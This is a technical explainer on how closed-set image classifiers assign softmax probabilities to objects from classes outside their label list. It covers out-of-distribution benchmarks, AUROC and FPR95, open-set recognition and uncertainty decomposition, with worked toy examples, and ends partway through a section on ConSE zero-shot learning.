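# What a classifier outputs when the true class is not among its labels

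## The fixed label list and the object that is not on it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. An image classifier with the labels "cat", "dog" and "truck" returns one of the three for every photograph. A classifier is closed-set if its developer fixes the list of labels before training and the program must choose from that list every time. These lists are short compared with the range of things a camera can photograph. ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs that researchers commonly use to train and compare image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, and the larger database it comes from has about 21,000. A photograph of an ordinary object can easily belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and a closed-set classifier trained on them will still return one.

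### How a neural classifier arrives at a label

A neural classifier has two stages, a feature extractor followed by a classification layer (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*). The feature extractor uses many layers of simple arithmetic to turn an image's pixels into a vector of numbers $z$, called the features. In a real network, $z$ has hundreds or thousands of entries, most of which don't correspond to anything with an English name.

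The classification layer stores one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. It multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the products, which gives the logit of the class:

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot z$$

Most networks also add a constant to each logit, the bias, which the example below leaves out. A logit can be any number, negative ones included. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

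$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one, whatever the input was. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. If one class's logit is 2 higher than another's, its probability is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large. The classifier returns the class with the largest probability (the argmax), and that probability is its confidence.

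Suppose a toy classifier measures three features (fur, pointed ears and wheels) and has the weights in the table. An ordinary cat has fur and pointed ears but no wheels, so $z = (1, 1, 0)$.

| Class | Fur weight | Ears weight | Wheels weight | Logit for the cat | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.880 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.119 |
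| Truck | −2 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The classifier returns "cat" with a confidence of 0.88. Most of the remainder goes to "dog", because the two classes have the same weights for fur and wheels and differ only in their weights for ears.

A real network gets its weights from training. The developer supplies the correct label for each training photograph, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$ of that label, which is 0.13 for the cat above and would be 7.1 if the correct label were "truck". Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The step for class $k$ is proportional to $(y_k - p_k)\,z$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the cat photograph moves the cat weights towards its own features and the dog weights away from them. The same errors, passed back through the network, also adjust the feature extractor. Every correct label comes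 from the list, so training favours features that separate the listed classes. Li and colleagues point out that learning to tell trucks from cars does not require a model to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

### What counts as an unseen class

An unseen class is not on the label list and had no training examples under a label of its own. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines the condition as the training and test data sharing no labels, so that $P_{train}(y) = 0$ for every test label $y$. Researchers call this semantic shift. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the distribution of the inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the relation between input and label, $P(y|x)$, stays the same.

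A pencil sketch of a cat is a case of covariate shift. The sketch has little fur texture, so the toy classifier might compute $z = (0.2, 1, 0)$, which gives logits of 2.4, 0.4 and −1.4 and a confidence of 0.86 in "cat". With other weights the drop in confidence could be much larger, but "cat" would still be the right answer and still be on the list. How strange a picture looks does not determine whether its class is on the list. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a fox with a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, both shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. The raincoat picture may look less like the training photographs than the fox does, but only the fox belongs to an unseen class.

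A photograph of a cat and a dog together is ambiguous because two labels on the list are correct, so dividing the probability between them is sensible. No label is correct for an object whose class is not on the list. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) summarize this difference in *Learning and the Unknown* as "uncertain is not unknown", and add that the system may not be uncertain about an unknown input.

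Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for methods that detect unfamiliar inputs, hold that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. But an image of pure static from a broken camera contains no object to label. It is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one from a different source than the training data, but it belongs to no class, listed or unlisted.

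A classifier can also be wrong when the true class is on its label list. A German shepherd has fur and pointed ears, so the toy classifier computes $z = (1, 1, 0)$, the same as for the cat, and returns "cat" at 0.88. This is a misclassification, since "dog" was available. The literature does not always distinguish this from the unseen case. Yang and colleagues describe a recent line of work, failure detection, that counts an image as in-distribution only when the model classifies it correctly. Under that definition the German shepherd is an OOD input, but a better model could make it in-distribution. A definition based on the label list does not change with the model.

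It is sometimes unclear whether a label covers an object. A new breed of dog is not an unseen class when "dog" is a label, but it is when the labels are breeds. Real lists often raise this problem. ImageNet-O, which is meant to contain only objects missing from the ImageNet-1K labels, has a class "pastry dough" although ImageNet-1K has "dough". In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) used dictionaries and taxonomy to decide such cases. They counted a Sumatran orangutan as known because "orangutan" is one of the synonyms that define the listed class, but they did not count a northern elephant seal as a "sea lion" because it lacks external ears. Yang and colleagues describe a harder case. If the only labels are "dog" and "vehicle", the network may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and then it is unclear whether a cat is new to it. The cat is an unseen class because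 it is not on the label list, but only the network's output can show whether the network treats it as new.

A photograph can also contain both a listed and an unlisted object. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if no listed object appears in it, even in the background. One of their examples shows a flying fox, an unlisted bat, with oranges behind it. A strong model labelled the picture "orange" with high confidence, which is correct because oranges are on the label list.

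The third hard case is an unlisted object that appeared in training photographs without its own label. Yang and colleagues observed that nearly every ImageNet picture labelled "aqualung" shows a diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a class in ImageNet-1K. A network trained on the thousand classes has therefore processed many aqualungs, all under the label "scuba diver". An aqualung alone on a workbench still belongs to an unseen class by the definition above, though the network could easily label it "scuba diver". Pretraining violates that definition more thoroughly when it includes labelled examples of the supposedly unseen classes. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) noticed that one of their models, a vision transformer, did unusually well with unseen classes, and traced this to such pretraining. For their experiments on bird species, car models and aircraft,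 they avoided networks pretrained on ImageNet because its classes overlap with those they wanted to hold back.

### Near and far, and how experiments produce them

Unseen classes differ in how much they resemble the known ones. For a classifier whose labels are cat, dog and truck, a wolf is a "near" unseen class because it resembles a dog, and a teapot is a "far" one because it resembles none of the three.

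One way to test a classifier on unseen classes is to hold out some of a dataset's classes during training. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the usual experiment trains the classifier on six and tests it on all ten. With TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the classifier trains on 20 classes, leaving 180 unseen. Researchers repeat the experiment with several different splits and average the results. The known and unseen pictures come from the same cameras and websites, which keeps covariate shift small. However, this method doesn't test the full classifier that people use.

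The other way is to train on the whole dataset and take the unseen classes from a second one. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that the second dataset may differ in more than its classes, introducing covariate shift into the test unnoticed. Yang, Wang and colleagues' *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of the benchmark above, includes such differences by design. Its near datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while its far datasets also differ in style, so a result on the far datasets reflects both differences.

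Whether a dataset's classes count as known or unknown depends on the classifier's label list. SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, is a far out-of-distribution dataset for CIFAR-10, whose labels are animals and vehicles. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the classifier trains on handwritten digits, so SVHN provides covariate-shifted examples of known classes.

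Researchers have no agreed measure of nearness. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues judged it by content, counting other photographs of specific objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. The thousand classes of ImageNet were too varied for this, so they sorted the test datasets by how well existing detection methods performed on them. Near datasets are therefore harder on ImageNet by definition. Vaze and colleagues used the tree of word meanings that ImageNet is built on and added up the number of steps from each candidate class to all the known ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) computed distances with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and used a clustering algorithm to form near, middle and far groups. When TinyImageNet supplied the known classes, two of the four distances no longer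 separated textures and scenery from the near datasets. Near and far are best read as the ends of a scale that changes somewhat from paper to paper.

Both ways of building a test fail if the supposedly unseen pictures contain known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the datasets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. A listed object appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi, but in only 2.5% of those from a selection of plants from the iNaturalist website. Some categories coincide with a listed class, as "hayfield" does with "hay", and some images happen to include a listed object, such as the plate in a photograph of a table knife. The splits that Vaze and colleagues built from ImageNet have the same problem in 41.6% of the hard images and 53.4% of the easy ones. When a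 classifier confidently and correctly identifies the listed object in such an image, the test counts the answer as mistaking an unseen class for a known one.

### AUROC and FPR95

Most experiments on unseen classes test whether a score, such as the confidence, is higher for inputs from known classes than for inputs from unseen ones. Suppose a classifier processes 20 pictures of known classes and 5 of unseen classes. Sixteen of the known pictures get a confidence above 0.95, and the other four get 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The unseen pictures get 0.93, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30.

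AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known picture has a higher score than a random unseen one. The 20 known and 5 unseen pictures form 100 pairs. The sixteen known pictures with the highest confidence scores are above all five unseen pictures, which accounts for 80 pairs. The other four are above 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the unseen pictures, which adds 10. The known picture therefore has the higher score in 90 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

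FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, uses a single threshold instead. Accepting 95% of the known pictures, 19 out of 20, requires a threshold of 0.60. Three of the five unseen pictures score at least 0.60, so FPR95 is 60%. AUROC can therefore look respectable even when the classifier accepts most unseen objects at that threshold.

Papers differ on which group counts as "positive". *OpenOOD* uses the known pictures, as here. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5*, uses the unseen ones, so its FPR95 is the share of known pictures wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unseen ones. In the example, that requires catching all five unseen pictures, which means flagging every picture that scores 0.93 or below. That includes 4 of the 20 known pictures, so the FPR95 is 20%, compared with 60% under the first convention. The AUROC is 0.90 under both.

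The contamination described above greatly inflates FPR95. If 57% of the "unseen" pictures contain known objects and score like other pictures of known objects, a flawless method would accept 95% of those contaminated pictures and have an FPR95 of about 54%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such pictures from four popular test sets, the measured FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases.

### Open-set recognition

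The task of classifying known classes correctly while rejecting unseen ones got its formal statement from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They began by measuring how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

The target classes are those that the system has to identify. If all three numbers are equal, openness is zero. The CIFAR-10 experiment with six known and four unseen classes comes to about 13%, and TinyImageNet with 20 and 180 comes to about 57%. They then defined open space as the region far from any training example, where there is no good basis for assigning a label. For a recognition function $f$ that equals 1 where the system accepts an input as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere, the open space risk $R_O(f)$ is the share of the accepted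 region that lies in open space. Open-set recognition is the problem of finding the $f$ that minimises

$$R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$$

where $R_E$ measures the errors on the training data and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. An ordinary closed-set method attends to the second term alone. In their illustration a linear classifier separates dogs from birds and frogs with a plane, everything on one side of the plane becomes "dog" however far away it lies, and a raccoon lands there.

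The openness formula has held up less well than the rest, because it depends only on the number of classes, not on which classes they are. Vaze and colleagues found that going from 1,000 to 10,000 unseen ImageNet classes lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points, while replacing the far classes with near ones lowered it by 5 to 6. The contamination of their splits makes the exact figures doubtful, but the easy (far) split had more of it, so the true gap between far and near classes may well be larger.

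Open-set recognition researchers call the classes on the list "known known classes" and the unseen ones "unknown unknown classes". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, also use "known unknowns" for uninteresting objects that a developer has gathered examples of and trained the network to label "other". Researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which developed separately from about 2017, use "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" instead. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of both fields, judge the two tasks to be essentially the same for classifiers. They attribute the differences to habit, since open-set researchers split one dataset and avoid extra training data, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets and often allow extra training data. The meanings still differ in one respect, because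 some OOD papers include covariate shift among the things to detect. A method that flags every sketch of a cat can therefore score well in one paper and badly in another.

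## What the probabilities mean when no label is correct

When the toy classifier gives a cat a probability of 0.88 for "cat", the natural reading of the number is $p(y = k \mid x)$, the probability that the true class $y$ is class $k$ given the image $x$. Katanyukul and Nakjai (2021), in *Recognition Awareness*, trace this reading to Bridle, who showed in 1990 that the softmax outputs of a well-trained classifier converge to the class probabilities. But every training example belongs to a listed class, so the outputs converge to probabilities that take this for granted. Let $s$ stand for "the true class is on the list". On Katanyukul and Nakjai's reading, the softmax estimates $p(y = k \mid x, s)$, the probability of class $k$ given the image and given that some label is correct. For any listed class, the two quantities differ by one factor:

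$$p(y = k \mid x) = p(y = k \mid x, s) \times p(s \mid x)$$

The softmax output estimates the first factor on the right. The other factor, $p(s \mid x)$, is the probability that the object belongs to one of the listed classes. The classifier doesn't output this factor, and reading the softmax output as $p(y = k \mid x)$ assumes that this probability is one.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, use this factorisation to explain overconfidence. Suppose a picture has a 0.1 chance of showing anything on the list and a 0.09 chance of showing a dog. Both numbers are low, as they should be for a fox, but the conditional probability of "dog", given that the picture shows something on the list, is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. Hsu and colleagues add that without out-of-distribution examples there is no principled way to learn either number in the division.

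Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul (2021), in *Latent Cognizance*, compared the two readings on artificial data whose exact probabilities they could calculate. They drew points in a plane from four overlapping bell-shaped clusters and trained a small network on three of them. The fourth, whose centre lies between the others, served as the unseen class. They repeated this in five settings, with the unseen cluster supplying between 10% and 94% of all points. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation from their cluster positions and shares, and it ignores their rounding of the points to whole numbers.

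| Share of points from the unseen cluster | Mean squared error, unconditional reading | Mean squared error, conditional reading | Chance that a point at the unseen cluster's centre is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0044 | 0.0017 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.0299 | 0.0009 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.0748 | 0.0017 | 0.056 |
| 91% | 0.1424 | 0.0010 | 0.013 |
| 94% | 0.1876 | 0.0008 | 0.009 |

The conditional reading fits much better, and its advantage grows with the share of unseen points. But all the test points came from the three known clusters, so the experiment supports the conditional reading only where known examples occur.

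The last column also shows why training cannot supply $p(s \mid x)$. The three known clusters were equally common in every setting, so the training data had the same distribution all five times, while the chance that the central point's class was on the list fell from 0.55 to 0.009. The exact conditional probabilities at that point are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 in all five settings. With 94% unseen points, a network that had learned its task perfectly would be 0.79 confident at a point with a 99% chance of belonging to none of its labels.

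### The constant that the softmax removes

The softmax uses only the gaps between logits, so its probabilities don't show how large the logits were. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 100 to each logit multiplies every exponential and their sum by $e^{100}$, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, as do logits of −98, −99 and −100. If a higher logit meant a better fit, an object that fits all three labels well could therefore get the same probabilities as an object that fits none. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score. It identifies the best of the available labels but is no evidence that this label fits well enough.

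Training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits either. The cross-entropy loss for an image with correct label $y$ is

$$-\ln p_y = -\ell_y + \ln \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit lowers the first term by $c$ and raises the second by $c$, so the loss stays the same. Marín (2026) points out in *ZeroPoint*, for a model that picks one of several text options, that the constant can be a different number $c(x)$ for every image. The training step for the class weights, $(y_k - p_k)\,z$, reflects this. The factors $y_k - p_k$ add up to zero over the classes, so under plain gradient descent the sum of all the weight vectors, which determines the average logit for given features, keeps its random starting value.

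In one of Marín's examples, a request about an alarm has three options that all fit badly. A softmax over the three gives each a probability of about 0.33, as it would if they all fit well. If one option fits slightly less badly than the others, it can get most of the probability.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) gives the unused constant a meaning. It treats the sum of the exponentials, $\sum_k e^{\ell_k}$, as proportional to the probability of the image itself, and adds a second term to the training objective to train the sum to match. An ordinary classifier computes the same sum, but its loss doesn't train the sum to measure the image's probability. Some rejection methods, such as the energy score, use the sum anyway, and a later section examines how well they work.

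### Beyond the training data

The cross-entropy loss is an average over the training images. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the network outputs $p(y = k \mid x, s)$ for every image that the training source can produce. Images that the source never produces are not part of the average, so the network's outputs for them don't affect the loss.

Suppose the toy classifier has a fourth feature, feathers, which is 0 for every cat, dog and truck. The training step for the feather weights is $(y_k - p_k) \times 0$, so they never change from their starting values. One copy of the classifier could start with feather weights of 0 for all three classes, and another with 5 for "cat" and 0 for the other two. Both copies output the same probabilities for every training picture and therefore have the same loss. A parrot with feathers and none of the other features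 has $z = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. The copy with zero feather weights gives it a probability of 0.333 for each label, while the other copy gives "cat" a probability of 0.987.

Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which would shrink the stray weight of 5 towards 0. But this penalty is a choice made in the training procedure, and nothing in the photographs of cats, dogs and trucks supports it over another choice. Weight decay also doesn't help with an unseen object that shares features with a known class, because the weights for those features have to be large.

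Herta and Voigt (2019) show the effect in a figure in *Radial Prediction Layers*. They trained a network on classes that form spirals in a plane, then tested it on a point far from all the training points. The network had fitted the spirals well, but it gave the distant point a high probability for one of the classes. The training data neither supported nor penalised that choice.

### Should the probabilities be equal?

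If the training data don't determine the output, a developer can still ask what it should be. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, argue that every classifier should give close to equal probabilities far from its training data, because inputs there typically have no relation to the task. Their argument relies on three unstated assumptions: that the classifier can tell such an input from a known one, that the input fits no label better than another, and that equal probabilities are the right way to express this.

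A classifier can tell two objects apart only if its features differ between them. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a method that used distances between features to detect the dogs reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. That network could not have given dogs equal probabilities for all three classes without doing the same for many cats. A better network might separate dogs from cats, but in the cluster experiment above even a perfect network could not separate known points from unseen ones, because the two can have the same coordinates.

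The claim that an unseen object favours no label is plausible for a picture of static but doubtful for a fox, which is far more like a dog than a truck. On the conditional reading, the ideal output for a fox is uneven, because if the animal were on the list it would most likely be a dog. An advocate of equal probabilities can reply that the fox, despite resembling a dog, has no chance of being any of the three listed classes, so the correct values are 0, 0 and 0. A softmax cannot output three zeros, but equal probabilities come closest. The squared distance from three zeros is $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is 0.33 for three equal probabilities and 0.815 for 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. This argument is better than the one from missing evidence, but it abandons the conditional reading and applies only if the fox is already known to be off the list.

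Equal probabilities would also throw away the useful fact that the fox resembles a dog. Meinke and Hein's own model avoids most of that loss. It mixes the classifier's output with equal probabilities, in proportion to the chance that the image comes from the training source. If this chance stands in for $p(s \mid x)$, the mixture for $M$ classes is

$$p(y = k \mid x) = p(y = k \mid x, s)\,p(s \mid x) + \frac{1}{M}\,\bigl(1 - p(s \mid x)\bigr)$$

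For a fox with $p(s \mid x) = 0.1$ and conditional probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 for cat, dog and truck, "dog" gets 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 / 3 = 0.39 and the other two get 0.305 each. "Dog" still ranks first, but its probability is far from certainty. This method requires an estimate of $p(s \mid x)$, which Meinke and Hein obtained by modelling the training images and a large collection of general images separately.

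The principle of indifference, which goes back to Laplace, assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) raises the standard objection that the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. If a quantity is uniformly distributed over a range, its reciprocal is not, although someone ignorant of one is just as ignorant of the other. Label lists have the same problem. With the labels cat, dog and truck, equal probabilities give vehicles a total of 1/3. If the developer replaces "truck" with "pickup", "fire engine" and "lorry", the total rises to 3/5, though nobody has learned anything about the object. This dependence matters little if the aim is only to keep each label's probability low.

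Equal probabilities are also the right output for an input that is equally likely to belong to each known class. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that a uniform distribution can represent either a complete lack of knowledge or exact knowledge that all outcomes are equally likely. In practice, the same ambiguity occurs at less extreme values. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet pictures to which several labels apply with pictures of unseen classes, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The difference may not matter to a system that only decides whether to act on the top label, since it should hold back in both cases. But it matters if the system must then choose what to do next, because a sharper photograph or a second label may resolve the ambiguous picture but not the one from an unseen class.

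The definition of conditional probability raises a more radical objection. If an object is certainly not on the list, then $p(s \mid x) = 0$, and the conditional probability of every label is 0 / 0, which is undefined. Equal probabilities are then no more correct than any others. Taking a limit doesn't help, because the result depends on the sequence chosen. The ratios 0.09 / 0.1, 0.009 / 0.01 and 0.0009 / 0.001 are all 0.9, and other sequences could stay at 1/3 or any other probability. An image seldom rules out every label completely, and the conditional probabilities are defined as long as some chance remains. But each one is then whatever its ratio happens to be, which gives no reason to expect them to be equal.

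Equal probabilities for unseen objects are a reasonable convention if a developer wants low confidence on them, but they do not follow from what the softmax estimates. The developer has to train for them, for instance by adding unrelated images with a target of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ labels. Those images then become part of the training data, and the loss still does not specify what the output should be for anything outside the enlarged set.

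### Independent yes/no outputs

The softmax ties the classes together by making them share a total of one. A network can instead have a separate yes/no output for each class, using the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(\ell_k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell_k}}$$

Applying a sigmoid to each logit turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and logits of −8, −9 and −10 into three values below 0.001. The softmax gives the same output for both sets. The sigmoid outputs differ because each sigmoid is equivalent to a softmax over the class's logit and a fixed logit of zero, so adding a constant to all the class logits changes the result. All the outputs can therefore be low at once, which seems to be what an unseen object requires.

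But these outputs are trained on the same examples as before. The "cat" output is trained with cats as positive examples and dogs and trucks as negative ones, so with enough data its best value is the same conditional probability, $p(\text{cat} \mid x, s)$. Ideal sigmoid outputs therefore add up to one, as softmax outputs do, wherever the known classes supply training examples. At the centre of the unseen cluster in Nakjai and colleagues' data, they would be 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. They can all be low only away from the training data, but the loss doesn't constrain them there, so they can also be high. For example, the parrot with a stray feather weight of 5 gets a sigmoid output of 0.993 for "cat".

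Marín's results suggest that training on examples with no correct option matters more than the form of the output. *ZeroPoint* measures every option against an "empty answer" whose score is fixed at zero. Marín removed the correct option from 30% of the training lists, making the empty answer the target. With the same text encoder and data, the fixed zero was only slightly better than an ordinary learned rejection class at separating lists with and without a correct option. A softmax trained only on lists with a correct option did far worse than either. A standard image classifier with sigmoid outputs is also trained without examples in which no label is correct.

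Herta and Voigt tried another kind of output, in which the class probabilities need not add up to one. They give each class a fixed point in the network's output space, and the probability of that class falls exponentially with distance from its point. An object far from all the points therefore gets a low probability for every class. When they trained such a network on part of ImageNet and tested it on the classes they had removed, its confidence was mostly low. This is encouraging, but the loss only pulls each training image towards the point of its own class. It does not keep unseen objects away from those points, and where an unseen object lands depends on the features it shares with the known classes.

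### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers divide a classifier's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the observations themselves, as when a photograph is too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. To measure the two, one needs several plausible settings of the network's weights, $\Theta$. Li and colleagues give the usual decomposition:

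$$\underbrace{H\bigl(E_\Theta[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E_\Theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $E_\Theta$ is the average over the settings, and $H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the settings disagree. If two networks classify a blurred animal and both give 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog", their average has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. For a parrot, one network might be certain of "cat" and the other certain of "dog". Their average and its entropy are the same as before, but now all of the entropy is epistemic.

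A single softmax output comes from one setting of the weights, so its disagreement term is zero and all its spread counts as aleatoric. It therefore cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. For example, the toy classifier gave the parrot a probability of 0.987 for "cat". Many copies of the classifier with different starting weights would give the parrot different probabilities, but each copy alone could still give one label a high probability.

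Disagreement between networks still does not measure whether an object's class is on the list. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited data from the known classes, only one setting of the weights remains plausible and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unseen classes still exist. When they trained a final layer with uncertain weights on airplanes, dogs and trucks, it became worse at detecting unseen classes as they added training data. Their argument does not hold for every feature, because a weight on a feature that never occurs in training, like the feather weight, stays uncertain however many cats the network processes. It does hold for the features that known classes use, and an unseen object made up of those features can get the same confident label from every network. The usual approximations can miss the uncertainty even far from the data. When Herta and Voigt drew their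 spiral network's weights from a probability distribution, the network sometimes remained highly confident about the distant point because the different draws mapped it to the same region of the last hidden layer.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) examines whether ordinary probability is suited to epistemic uncertainty. One alternative is to output a set of distributions instead of one. The single distribution with 1/3 for each class then represents knowledge that cat, dog and truck are equally likely, and the set of all distributions over the three represents complete ignorance. A uniform softmax output doesn't distinguish these two states. But every distribution in the set still divides a total probability of one among cat, dog and truck, so none assigns any to parrot.

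## Which trained classes receive the probability, and what that tells about the object

A classifier tends to give most of the probability for an object from an untrained class to the trained class whose features, as computed by the network, are most similar to the object's. This similarity can differ from the resemblance a person would expect. For example, the network may compute similar features for a fox and a cat.

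### Nearness in learned features

The gap between two logits sets the ratio between the two probabilities, and it comes from the class weights:

$$\ln\frac{p_j}{p_k} = (w_j - w_k)\cdot z$$

A feature affects this ratio only if the two classes have different weights for it. The toy classifier's "cat" and "dog" differ only in their ears weights, so the gap between their logits is twice the ears feature, and nothing else about an animal affects the choice between these two labels.

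A fox has fur and fairly pointed ears. A plain aeroplane has no fur, but its tail fin might register faintly as a pointed ear and its landing gear as small wheels. The toy classifier then gives these results:

| Object | Features (fur, ears, wheels) | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | (1, 0.8, 0) | 3.6, 2.0, −2.8 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| Plain aeroplane | (0, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.2, −0.4, 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

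The ideal conditional probabilities for a fox favour "dog", but the toy classifier returns "cat" because it uses only pointed ears to tell the two apart. A fox's snout and gait might favour "dog", but the classifier has no feature for either. Changing the bias doesn't solve the problem. Adding 1 to every "dog" logit would give a floppy-eared animal with $z = (1, 0, 0)$ a probability of 0.73 for "dog", but the fox would still get 0.64 for "cat".

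The classifier labels the aeroplane "truck", which is also a vehicle, but the probability of "cat" is only 0.04 lower. If the fin were slightly sharper, giving an ears value of 0.35 instead of 0.3, the classifier would return "cat". The probabilities are close together because all three features are small, an effect the next section explains.

The weights of a class can also serve as a prototype of it, a point in feature space that stands for the class. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) measures the semantic distance between ImageNet classes in this way. It combines the distances from ten networks of different designs, because each network's distances contain some noise of its own. However, the classification layer doesn't actually choose the nearest prototype. It chooses the class with the largest product $w_k \cdot z$, and the squared distance is

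$$\lVert z - w_k\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,w_k\cdot z + \lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

The two rules always agree only if all the weight vectors have the same length. In the toy classifier, the fox is closer to the dog weights (squared distance 5.64) than to the cat weights (6.44), but "cat" has the larger logit because its weight vector is longer. "Nearest class" is used here as shorthand for the class with the largest logit.

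The label list can influence the features themselves. In *AutoNovel*, Han, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) wanted a network to sort unlabelled pictures of new classes into groups. They report that training the features on the known labels first made them too specialised to those classes, and that they represented the new ones poorly. Instead, they first turned pictures of both known and new classes by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle, which needs no labels. They then used the known labels to adjust only the last layers. A network trained this way might well keep a feature for snouts, but a classification layer for cats, dogs and trucks would still use it only as far as it helped to separate those three classes.

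Researchers usually measure nearness in meaning by counting steps along WordNet, ImageNet's tree of word meanings, but the tree has gaps. Yang and colleagues note that WordNet doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore", although cattle are herbivores. They also found classes that are far apart in the tree even though their pictures have similar content, which is partly why they spent 20 hours selecting 637 unseen classes by hand. A study that relies on tree distance can therefore count a visually reasonable guess as a distant one.

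### What an ImageNet network returns for other categories

In *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*, Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) tested how much a network's probabilities reveal about categories it was not trained on. Their method, ConSE, used the probabilities from a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes to guess the category names of pictures from other ImageNet categories.

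One figure in the paper lists the network's top five labels for several pictures. For a Steller sea lion, the first four are "sea lion", "carpenter's plane", "cowboy boot" and "loggerhead turtle", in that order. The figure doesn't give the probabilities, so the plane and the boot may have received very little.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Norouzi and colleagues picked the pictures by hand to show cases where ConSE works well and a few where it fails. Also, a Steller sea lion is a sea lion, so the label list contains a correct answer and the class is not strictly unseen. The same is true of the golden hamster in that figure, which the network labels "hamster". Yang and colleagues point out that this can happen throughout ImageNet, because categories above or below a listed class in the tree can contain pictures of that class.

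To get from listed labels to unlisted names, ConSE uses word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, here 500, that a separate program assigns to a word based on the words that tend to occur near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Norouzi and colleagues trained theirs on 5.4 billion words from Wikipedia. For each picture, ConSE averages the vectors of the $T$ most probable labels, weighted by their probabilities:

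$$f(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(\hat{y}_t \mid x)\, s(\hat{y}_t)$$

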